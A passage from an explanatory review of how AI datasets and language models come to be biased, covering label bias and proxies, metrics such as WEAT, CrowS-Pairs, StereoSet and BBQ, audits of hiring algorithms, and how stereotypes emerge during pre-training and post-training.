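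This also limits what a developer can achieve by deleting proxies. In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a shorter account of the same experiments, Ceccon and colleagues report removing features from the Adult data one at a time. The sAUC for gender fell from 0.93 with 13 features to 0.56 with five, and flipped labels then had much less effect on the gap. But the labels were still wrong, so deleting proxies can spread the resulting errors more evenly without reducing their number.

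### Leaving a group out altogether

Ceccon and colleagues also asked whether a group with some wrong labels would do better if the training data excluded it. When 20% of the group's positive labels were flipped, excluding the group reduced the average gap in six of the eight comparisons. They conclude that adding disadvantaged groups without checking their labels can do more harm than good.

The evidence for this is weak. In five of the six cases, the improvement was smaller than the variation between training runs. The exception was marital status in the Adult data, where removing unmarried people reduced the gap by 0.13. Removing them reduced the gap even when their labels were correct, from 0.36 to 0.29. About 45% of married people had high incomes, against 7% of unmarried people, so a model trained only on married people was probably more likely to predict a high income for anyone. That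 helps unmarried people who do have high incomes, but it also causes mistakes for those who don't, which the equal opportunity gap does not measure.

### How far this challenges the focus on representation

Ceccon and colleagues argue that researchers have overemphasized underrepresentation in training data. Their results show that a group's share of the data can be a poor predictor of how a model will treat that group, but they give much less support to the idea that missing groups rarely matter.

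One reason is that most of the experiments used simple tables in which the same patterns, such as the link between education and income, probably hold for everyone. The results might have differed if the groups had needed different rules, as in the two-rule example. Facial analysis may be such a case, given the high error rates for darker-skinned women in Gender Shades.

Dataset size also matters. Adult has nearly 49,000 records, so deleting 80% of the women in the training data still leaves more than 2,000 of them. If a hospital had data on only 50 patients from a minority, the same deletion would leave 10.

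The experiments also only removed people from datasets, which were often already unbalanced. Dark-skinned patients made up 14% of the skin images before any deletion. The researchers did not test the effect of adding more people.

Underrepresentation had some effect in the two image collections, which come closest to a case where the groups differ in the model's input. Deleting 20% of the women from the chest X-ray data raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.04, although deleting 80% raised it only to 0.03. In the skin data, accuracy averaged over positive and negative cases was originally about one point higher for dark-skinned patients. After the researchers deleted 20% of them, it was three points lower. These changes are small compared with the effect of flipping many labels.

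A model can perform worse for one group even when the groups are equal in size and the labels are good. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) trained a model to outline breast tumours in MRI scans, using outlines drawn by experts for 349 patients in each of three age groups. They scored the overlap between the model's outlines and the experts' from 0 to 1. The model averaged 0.730 for patients aged 40 or under and 0.770 for those over 55. Giving each age group the same mix of easy and hard cases only reduced the gap from 0.040 to 0.036. Tumours in the younger patients were larger and varied more in size, which may have made them harder to learn.

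Label bias increased this difference by 66%, to 0.066, when Parikh and colleagues trained a model on outlines drawn by a program that was less accurate for younger patients. Developers who use one model to label data for the next could repeat this mistake on a large scale.

### The Data Bias Profile

A developer who suspects bias in a dataset first needs to know which kind it is. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data but doesn't specify how. Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile of three numbers that a developer can calculate from the dataset itself.

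- **Representation difference** is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. For gender in the Adult data, it is 0.68 − 0.32, or 0.36.
- **Separation difference** is a warning sign of label bias. It measures how much better a model ranks positive cases above negative ones for the advantaged group, using comparisons both within and across groups.
- **sAUC** measures the strength of the proxies.

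The separation difference is the average of two differences in how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, the first within groups and the second across them. Suppose the model does this 90% of the time within the advantaged group and 80% of the time within the disadvantaged group, a difference of 0.10. Across groups, it ranks advantaged positives above disadvantaged negatives 95% of the time, but disadvantaged positives above advantaged negatives only 65% of the time, a difference of 0.30. The separation difference is then 0.20.

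When the researchers added one kind of bias at a time, the number for that bias usually rose and the others stayed fairly stable. The profile also helped predict which remedy would work. Removing the strongest proxy greatly reduced unfairness toward unmarried people in the Adult data, where proxies were strong, but made almost no difference in Folktables, where they were weak.

The separation difference is the least reliable of the three. It barely responded to flipped labels in Compas, even though criminal records are a well-known source of label bias. It can also give a false alarm when a group is harder to predict, as younger patients were in the MRI study. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to tell biased data from real differences between groups, and they offer no threshold for how much bias is too much.

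Their test also used random flips, which make labels harder to predict, but biased labels can be very predictable. If managers always reject graduates of women's colleges, a model can learn that rule perfectly, and the separation difference may not reveal the bias. The cost scores in Obermeyer and colleagues' study looked fair by a similar kind of check, and the researchers could see the bias only after they compared the scores with a different measure of need.

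### Repairing the labels

Obermeyer and colleagues describe label bias as fixable, and their remedy was to choose a better label. They could do this because the hospital had records of diagnoses and blood tests as well as bills. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to collect several possible labels and compare them. If models trained on different reasonable labels select very different people, the developer at least knows that the choice of label matters.

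Without a better label, a developer can try to correct the existing one mathematically. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) mentions earlier methods that give some records more weight, or adjust the loss function for errors that are more common in one group. These methods depend on assumptions about how the errors arose. Suppose 48% of a group have positive labels, and the developer believes that 20% of the true positives were wrongly marked negative. The corrected share is:

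48% / (1 − 0.20) = 60%

If the developer had assumed an error rate of 40%, the answer would have been 80%. The developer can't tell from the biased labels which figure is right. The 2026 paper instead proposes changing the model's inputs to interpretable features drawn from a rubric. This could keep the model from using details such as the name of a college, but the labels would still influence how much weight it gave each rubric item.

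Developers need some trustworthy labels to check the result of any method. Parikh and colleagues call an unreliable test set a "biased ruler". When they tested their expert-trained model against the program's outlines instead of the experts', the age gap appeared to be 0.056 instead of 0.040. A test set that contains the same errors as the training data could instead hide a gap. Ceccon and colleagues therefore recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups mainly for testing, but they warn against treating their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

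Skewed labels are harder to correct in hiring than in health care because hiring has no equivalent of a blood test. An employer could ask several experienced reviewers to rate a few hundred old applications with names and colleges hidden, and test the model against their ratings. Those ratings would still be opinions, because the company never saw how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job.

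## What intrinsic bias is and how it is detected

Intrinsic bias is bias in a model's internal representations or word probabilities, and researchers can look for it before anyone has put the model to use. They call unequal results in a real task extrinsic bias. An audit of a hospital's or an employer's software usually looks for extrinsic bias by comparing the software's decisions about different groups.

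*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of intrinsic and extrinsic bias. A word embedding has intrinsic bias if words for men lie closer to words about careers, and words for women closer to words about family. A program that uses the embedding to work out whom a pronoun refers to has extrinsic bias if it links "he" to the farmer in "The nurse treated the farmer because he was screaming", but fails when the pronoun is "she".

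The difference matters for correction because a developer can change one kind of bias without changing the other. If a developer edits an embedding until its intrinsic score reaches zero, a program built on it may still make more mistakes about female farmers. Testing only the pronoun program, however, tells the developer little about the next product built on the same embedding.

Intrinsic bias is also easy to confuse with implicit bias. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) explains that "intrinsic" refers to where a bias lies and "implicit" to how openly a model expresses it. A chatbot that steers women towards clerical jobs without mentioning their sex shows implicit, extrinsic bias.

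### Word association tests

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017. They modelled it on psychology's Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories by pressing keys. Psychologists take faster responses to a pairing, such as women with family, as a sign of a stronger association.

An embedding has no reaction time, so WEAT uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two words' lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The tester chooses two sets of target words, X and Y (such as male and female words), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (such as career and family words). For each target word w:

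s(w) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B

effect size = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across X and Y

If male words average 0.10 on s, female words average −0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.15, the effect size is 0.24 / 0.15, or 1.6. The maximum is 2, and zero means no difference. To check that a result is not due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the target words between X and Y and counts how often the shuffled sets produce a difference at least as large as the original.

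Caliskan and colleagues found that common embeddings reproduced associations that psychologists had measured in people. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that words such as "brother" and "grandfather" were closer to science words than female words were. Psychologists have long argued about what the test given to people measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one view, that the test reflects statistical patterns in people's surroundings more than deep-seated prejudice. An embedding learns only from such patterns, so WEAT's results fit this view well.

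The test is sensitive to the choice of words. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that a Spanish version used overly literal translations of the English lists. "Amy" has upper-class connotations in Spanish-speaking communities, and most of the nouns for science and art were grammatically feminine. Shared grammatical gender by itself pulls words together in an embedding. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

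### Paired sentences and the meaning of 50%

Later language models represent a word with different numbers in different sentences, so researchers began to compare whole sentences. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) contains 1,508 sentence pairs that US crowdworkers wrote to cover nine types of bias. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the words that identify a group.

In the invented pair "Old people forget things" and "Young people forget things", the tester hides each shared word in turn and records the probability that the model gives it. The tester does not score "old" or "young", so the result does not depend on which word is more common.

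| Hidden word | Probability in the "old" sentence | Probability in the "young" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| people | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| forget | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| things | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sum of the logarithms | −5.5 | −6.9 |

In this pair, the stereotypical sentence, the one with "old", has the higher total. The model's bias score is the percentage of all pairs in which the stereotypical sentence scores higher, and the target is 50%.

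A fair model would score 50% because it has no consistent preference. A model that had learned nothing would also score about 50%, because it would be guessing, and so would a model with strong stereotypes about some groups and equally strong opposite ones about others. The score also ignores the size of each preference. If the two probabilities of "forget" had been 0.0400 and 0.0399, the pair would have counted the same.

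Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, deal with the guessing problem by offering a third option. The model chooses among a stereotyped word, an anti-stereotyped word and an unrelated one, such as "fish". Öztürk et al. (2023), in *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?*, explain that the unrelated option checks whether the model can tell sense from nonsense. StereoSet combines the two results:

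overall score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

The language score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model rates a meaningful word as more likely than the unrelated one. The stereotype score is the percentage in which it rates the stereotypical word as more likely than its opposite.

| Model | Language score | Stereotype score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
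| Ideal | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Fluent but stereotyped | 90 | 60 | 72 |
| Less fluent but balanced | 72 | 50 | 72 |
| Guessing at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The guessing model no longer looks ideal, but two very different models now tie at 72, so a developer needs to see both component scores. The unrelated option also cannot detect that a model knows little about a particular group, because a fluent model that has read almost nothing about a small religious minority would still reject "fish" and then guess between the other two words.

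### Question sets

BBQ, a question-answering test that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, includes some questions that can't be answered from the information given. For example, a story might say only that a 22-year-old and a 70-year-old took a computing course, and then ask who failed. The correct answer is that there is not enough information, and a model that names the older student has relied on a stereotype.

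Other versions supply the evidence, for instance that the 22-year-old never handed in any work. These show whether a stereotype can override the facts. They also reveal whether a model has learned to answer "not enough information" to every question about age, which is correct when the evidence is missing but wrong when it is supplied.

BBQ is closer to extrinsic testing than CrowS-Pairs is, because the model has to produce an answer. But few people ask chatbots the kind of question BBQ uses, such as who failed a course, so a good result does not establish how the model would rank job applicants.

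### Reading hidden states

A language model's hidden states are the internal representations in its layers. Researchers often examine them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to guess from the hidden states which group a text concerns. They usually report the probe's AUC, the ranking measure that Ceccon and colleagues used for the strength of proxies. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

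Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, found that probes score almost exactly 1 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". This score is weak evidence of prejudice, since any competent model has to register which pronoun a sentence contains. On more realistic text, where about seven in ten sentences mention no group, the same probe on the same model might score 0.70.

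Most of that drop is unavoidable. Suppose a share α of the texts contains a clear sign of the group. The probe can rank two texts correctly if at least one has such a sign, and otherwise has to guess. For groups that the model separates very clearly, Hai and Li's formula for the best possible score then reduces to:

highest AUC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

When α is 0.3, the highest possible AUC is 0.755, however strongly the model encodes the group. With only 50 texts about each group, the AUC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a score of 0.55 could easily be luck. Hai and Li advise auditors in that position to report that the test was too weak, instead of declaring the model unbiased.

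A probe can also measure attitudes. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, then measured how the pleasantness of "person" changed when they described the person as, for example, white or black. Asking a model to check its first answer for stereotypes reduced the overall variation by an average of 73% to 88%, depending on the model, but the difference grew for some categories.

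In September 2026 a Polish team proposed a way to compare two versions of the same model. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, start from the problem that fine-tuning rearranges a model's representations, so the raw numbers before and after are not comparable. They instead describe each sentence by its cosine similarities to 1,000 fixed "anchor" sentences, which both versions of the model process. They then measure how far sentences about a group lie from positive sentences ("This person is trustworthy") and from negative ones ("This person is unreliable"):

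B = average distance to the negative sentences − average distance to the positive sentences

bias shift = B in the fine-tuned model − B in the original model

If a group's sentences originally lie 2.1 from the negative sentences and 2.0 from the positive ones, B is 0.1. If fine-tuning changes these distances to 1.9 and 2.2, B becomes −0.3 and the shift is −0.4, so the group's sentences have moved towards the negative ones.

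Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma on harmful and harmless data, then compared the shift with changes in the models' output on three benchmarks. The two were significantly correlated in 15 of 18 settings, and the strongest correlation had an absolute value of 0.84. The method takes about three minutes per model, while the benchmarks take 9 to 156 minutes.

The method's main limitation is that it detects only change. If the original model is prejudiced and fine-tuning doesn't alter that prejudice, the shift is zero. When the researchers separately trained 21 more versions of Llama, the shift jumped once 10% of the data was harmful, but it did not distinguish between larger amounts. They therefore recommend the method for detecting when fine-tuning has made a model more biased, but not for identifying which groups are affected. The method also requires access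 to hidden states, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

### Whether intrinsic scores predict behaviour

Much research on debiasing has assumed that a lower intrinsic bias score means a fairer product. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this with word2vec and fastText embeddings on two tasks, pronoun resolution in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. They made each embedding more or less biased by varying amounts, trained a program on every version, and checked whether the program's errors changed along with the embedding's WEAT score.

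They found no relationship that held across the experiments. The clearest correlation was in the pronoun task, which concerns gender and careers, as WEAT does, but it was moderate with word2vec and absent with fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation with the gap in missed cases was positive under one method of altering the embeddings and negative under the other. They found no positive correlation for gender bias in Spanish. They advised developers to test applications directly.

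Later studies traced part of the mismatch to the tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the tasks. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even when the WEAT score was zero, the pronoun program had an accuracy gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

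The choice of data matters for newer models too. One intrinsic measure had correlated strongly with bias in a task when researchers calculated both on the same dataset, but *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that the correlation disappeared when the intrinsic measure used a different dataset. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several intrinsic measures with bias in guessing people's occupations from their biographies. A variant of WEAT tracked that bias closely, while CrowS-Pairs tracked it less closely.

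*Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured bias the same way in the pre-trained model and in the task, and found that biases can carry over from one to the other when users adapt a model through prompts. In its literature review, *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed, with weak links between intrinsic bias and task bias in some fine-tuning studies and stronger links for prompting and summarisation.

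An intrinsic score therefore seems most informative when it uses the same words and data as the task, but a developer who has those could usually test the model on the task itself. The scores are useful as an early warning that takes little effort, or for comparing versions of one model, as Jeliński and colleagues do, but they are poor evidence that a product is fair.

### Passing explicit tests and failing implicit ones

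The dialect study by Hofmann and colleagues showed that a model can also do well on questions that are obviously about bias and badly on less obvious ones. To study this, Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). Their preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), reports that GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of BBQ's unanswerable questions and showed little bias on two other benchmarks.

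The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models lists of words and told them to write one of two group labels beside each word. For groups a and b, with stereotypes A and B, the score is:

bias = (share of a's words that fit stereotype A) + (share of b's words that fit stereotype B) − 1

In one run, GPT-4 labelled 14 school subjects "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven "girl" subjects were in the humanities, and five of the seven "boy" subjects were in science or mathematics, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another run, it labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

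A second test measured bias in decisions. A model wrote short profiles of two people, such as a Black and a White job candidate, and recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. Across 33,600 prompts, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes in each test, though the bias was weaker in the decision test. The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts. The word test predicted the decisions better than a measure based on embeddings did.

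The format of the tests explains part of the contrast. BBQ lets a model decline to answer, and a question about which of two people is a criminal looks like a test of prejudice. Labelling school subjects looks harmless, and the instructions don't let the model decline. Post-training may also widen the gap, as it seems to have done with dialect.

One objection to the word test is that it creates some of the bias it measures, since a person told to label "physics" either "girl" or "boy" might also fall back on a stereotype they reject. An experiment in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) supports this objection. X asked eight recent models to guess the social status of people with Chilean surnames. When the models had to divide 100 points among possible schools and universities, seven gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames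 than to common ones. The difference reached 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. When X let the models answer that a surname was not enough information, four of the eight did so every time.

X then asked the models to score applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid, changing only the surname. For five models, including Gemini, any effect of an elite surname was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The largest effect was barely within that limit, and the results for the other two models were too imprecise to show whether they met it. The strength of a model's associations did not reliably predict its decisions (correlation 0.201), although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

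These results need not contradict those of Bai and colleagues. X gave the models four kinds of relevant evidence about each applicant and had them score applicants one at a time. The earlier study gave only short profiles of the candidates, and the model had to assign one of them the lesser job. A stereotype can influence a choice more when there is little other evidence, a contrast that BBQ also builds into its questions. The models and stereotypes also differed between the two studies, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better training.

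### What aggregate audits miss

An audit of real decisions can still miss the bias in them, as a Stanford-led study of pymetrics showed. The platform scores applicants on how they play online games and tries to remove bias from every model it builds. For the study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained data on about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. As Fortune (2026) notes, they disputed the question the company had asked in its own pooled audit, but not the audit's arithmetic.

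Overall, the platform recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which looks acceptable because it is well above the four-fifths (0.80) threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. About 10.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, and 5.3% against Asian applicants. Some of these positions attracted many people, so they received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the tool had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have advanced.

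The significance test uses the following formula, where p is the two groups' combined selection rate and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes:

z = (difference in selection rates) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. If the tool recommends 58 of 100 White applicants and 16 of 40 Black applicants for a job, the ratio of the two rates is 0.69, but z is only 1.93, so the difference would not count as significant. With twice as many applicants and the same rates, z would be 2.73. Auditing each position separately can therefore miss bias in positions with few applicants. The study also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and about 60% of all applicants had not stated theirs. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the problem.

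They recommend that auditors measure every position separately, and note that New York City's guidance on its hiring-algorithm law lets a vendor pool data from several employers.

Comparing groups also cannot show whether the same individuals are rejected repeatedly. If two employers each reject half of their applicants, they may reject the same half or different halves. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, more than would happen if the decisions were independent. One reason is that the platform reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. In a simulation, people had to apply to 25 positions before the chance of being rejected everywhere fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

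### Groups that benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can reveal bias only against the groups its designers thought to include. CrowS-Pairs, for example, covers stereotypes common in the United States. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) points out that an American expert might never think to test for caste, so a prejudice against certain Indian surnames could go unnoticed. The paper proposes an algorithm that searches an embedding for biased associations without requiring them to be specified in advance.

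*Out of Sight Out of Mind* (Elsafoury and Hartmann, 2025) tested 23 models on 270 marginalised groups and 60 dominant ones in Egypt, 21 other Arab countries, Germany, the UK and the US. An earlier study of Arabic had used the same groups as in the US and France, although racial and religious minorities differ between countries. In English and German, the models associated many marginalised groups with offensive language more strongly than they did dominant groups. In most of the German models, this association was stronger for Syrian and Afghan refugees than for Germans, but sometimes weaker for Ukrainian refugees than for Germans. A benchmark with a single category for refugees would have hidden this difference.

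Even a test that covers the right groups may not work in every language. One of the tests counts how often a model completes a sentence with a word from a list of hurtful terms. The model Bloom scored 27% in English, 11.2% in Modern Standard Arabic and 1.4% in German. The list has 3,360 entries for English but only 1,147 for Arabic, and some of the Arabic entries are English words, so it probably misses many Arabic insults. List length doesn't fully explain the scores, because the German list is longer than the Arabic one, at 2,043 entries, yet German scored lowest. Elsafoury and Hartmann add that completions in Arabic and German were more often irrelevant to the prompt, which also lowers the score.

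Some rarely discussed groups, such as Ahmadis in the Arab world, had particularly low bias scores on a paired-sentence test. Elsafoury and Hartmann suggest that the models may have no associations with these groups because Arabic news sites seldom mention them. If so, a low score would reflect absence from the training data rather than fair treatment. But a model with no associations with a group should score near 50% on such a test, because its preference between the paired sentences would be random. A lack of associations alone therefore does not readily explain a very low score. Counting how often each group appears in the training text, as Schwöbel and colleagues did for countries, would help settle the question.

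## How language models acquire stereotypes during training

Counting words in the training text can help show where a model's stereotypes come from. Researchers can also follow a model through training to see when it learns them, or change the text to see whether it still learns them.

### From co-occurrence to association

Training moves a model's probabilities towards the proportions in its training text. If "the nurse said that" appears 100 times, followed by "she" 85 times and by "he" 15 times, the model ends up assigning "she" a probability of about 0.85 after that phrase.

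A language model uses the same parameters to process "nurse" wherever the word appears, so what it learns from one sentence affects its predictions in others. If "nurse" often appears near "gentle" in the training data, the model may predict words that suggest gentleness even in a new sentence about a nurse.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance:

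PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u and v together) / (P(u) × P(v))]

A hypothetical collection of text has 100,000 passages, of which 1,000 contain "librarian" and 2,000 contain "quiet". If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in about 20 passages (1% × 2% × 100,000). They actually appear together in 80, so their PMI is log₂(80/20), or 2. "Loud" also appears in 2,000 passages, but only 10 of these contain "librarian", so the PMI of that pair is log₂(10/20), or −1. The difference of 3 measures how much more strongly "librarian" is associated with the stereotype "quiet" than with its opposite in this text.

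### When the bias appears

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Many came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers publish the checkpoints and the training text. The researchers measured bias mainly with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, where the score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype.

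The table tracks OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The language score measures how well the model guesses a passage's last word, and a perfect score is 1.

| Stage | Share of pre-training completed | CrowS-Pairs score | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 46.1% | 0.00 |
| Step 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% | 0.07 |
| Step 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% | 0.15 |
| End of pre-training | 100% | 59.7% | 0.21 |
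| After supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 59.1% | 0.18 |
| Finished assistant | 100% | 59.7% | 0.16 |

Bias rose by 12 points in about the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was learning basic language skills, and by less than two points in the rest. Post-training barely changed the overall bias score, though some categories moved in opposite directions, with nationality rising from 53.2% to 57.9% and race falling from 59.4% to 56.3%.

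The untrained model's parameters were random, so its score of 46.1% probably reflects accidents such as the length of the words in each sentence, not opposition to stereotypes. This matters for the 111 pairs about religion, where the score rose from 20.7% to 43.2% during pre-training. Judged against the ideal of 50%, the trained model seems to lean against religious stereotypes, although training moved it a long way towards them.

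The CrowS-Pairs score correlated with the language score at 0.90 across the 40 pre-training checkpoints. That alone is weak evidence of a link, since any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate. Yahia and colleagues therefore also compared the model's preferences with its training text. One of their test items contrasts "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with the same sentence about "diligent" people. For each item, they counted how often the words in each pair appeared within 40 words of each other in a large sample of the training text. They then subtracted the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the anti-stereotypical pair ("Italy" and "diligent") from that of the stereotypical pair ("Italy" and "lazy").

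They then tested whether the models showed a stronger stereotypical preference on items with a larger difference, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no such correlation. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant in OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B on both benchmarks. In OLMo 2, it rose sharply early in pre-training, and post-training largely preserved it.

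This is good evidence that the models learned stereotypes from the text. It doesn't prove that they learned them from the counted word pairs, because a text in which "Italy" often appears near "lazy" probably expresses the same stereotype in many other ways.

### Random seeds and data recipes

Two models can also differ in bias by chance. Training starts from random parameters and presents the text in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models, each with 410 million parameters, that differed only in their seeds. Overall scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied much more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the difference amounts to 14 pairs. The seed closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest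 on StereoSet, so a developer could not simply pick the fairest one.

The researchers also compared 25 models with the same design but different mixtures of training text. The effects were inconsistent, as five of the comparisons show.

| Change to the training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Reddit from the Dolma 1.7 collection | 56.2% → 56.3% | 61.0% → 60.4% |
| Remove FLAN, a set of instruction examples, from Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% → 55.3% | 61.0% → 61.4% |
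| Keep the top 10% of Falcon+CC by a quality filter | 56.1% → 59.8% | 61.7% → 63.7% |
| Keep the top 10% of DCLM-Baseline by the same filter | 59.2% → 57.3% | 61.9% → 62.9% |
| Keep the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline by an educational filter | 59.2% → 52.0% | 61.9% → 60.0% |

Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Removing FLAN lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score and raised the score for physical appearance.

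Most of these differences are too small to support advice about which sources to remove. The 95% confidence interval for each score extends about two points either way, and the researchers tested only one seed per recipe. The main exception is the strict educational filter, which lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by seven points. But it had a much smaller effect on StereoSet, and filters of this kind can also remove nearly all text in African American Language.

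### Causal tracing

If bias scores stay level during post-training, the model may still produce the same preference in a new way. Yahia and colleagues checked this with causal tracing, which changes a model's internal representations to see which of them affect its output. The procedure has three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The researchers give the model both versions of a sentence, such as the "lazy" and "diligent" ones about Italy, and record its internal representations for every token at every layer. The model's preference is the difference between the two sentences' average log-probabilities per token.
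2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the numbers that encode "Italy", so the model has much less information about which group the sentence describes.
3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run, but put back the clean numbers for one token at one layer. If the preference returns, it depends on information present at that point.

The result is the share of the lost preference that comes back:

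share recovered = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For gender stereotypes in OLMo 2 1B, the average preference was 0.241 in the clean run and 0.145 in the corrupted run. Restoring the group word at the first layer raised it to about 0.212, recovering 70% of the drop.

The researchers made these measurements for gender, race and profession in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, before and after post-training. Much the same points mattered in both versions. The researchers then restored the post-trained model with numbers from the pre-trained one, and vice versa. At the first layer, the share recovered was within 0.024 of the result with the model's own numbers.

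Post-training also did little to weaken the preferences themselves. Of the nine changes the researchers measured, only three were statistically distinguishable from zero, and all three were increases. The largest was a 14.1% rise for stereotypes about professions in OLMo 2.

These findings suggest that post-training left the models' use of stereotypes mostly intact. They are weaker evidence of where a stereotype is located. Restoring the group word at the first layer mostly gives the model back the information about which group the sentence describes, so the preference's return is unsurprising. In the OLMo 2 example, 60% of the preference also remained despite the noise. Some of that may be unrelated to the group, since a model can assign one adjective a higher probability than another regardless of whom it describes.

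### Whether correction has to start in pre-training

Yahia and colleagues show that ordinary post-training can leave stereotypes in place, which fits the earlier finding that human feedback hid dialect prejudice without removing it. They conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pre-training, but a bias that appears early does not necessarily have to be corrected early. The post-training they studied was meant to produce a useful assistant, so its failure to remove stereotypes is weak evidence about methods designed to remove them. They also did not test any remedy in pre-training.

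The models were also small. The largest had 13 billion parameters, and those used for causal tracing had 1 to 1.5 billion. The main benchmarks were sentence pairs, which can miss changes in what a model writes. The researchers also tried the question-answering test BBQ, but the smaller models tended to choose a particular answer letter whatever the question.

Post-training appears to have far more influence when researchers ask for stories. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) used four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B to generate 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, with prompts that did not state the workers' gender. Compared with the pre-trained model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third.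 If women had been half the workers in the pre-trained model's stories, they would be about 76% after the third stage.

Part of the first jump may come from the prompts, because the pre-trained model had to continue a text while the later versions received an instruction. This difference doesn't affect the later increases. Post-training made women more common across occupations, but the stereotypes persisted in relative terms, with the model still more likely to choose a woman for some jobs than for others.

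Word counts do not explain this shift well. The text used in the first stage had only 7.7% more female words than male ones, a surplus Gadhia and colleagues consider too small to account for the effect, and it associated most of the 15 occupations mainly with men. Post-training can evidently affect gender bias even when the score on sentence pairs stays level.

### Experiments that change the training text

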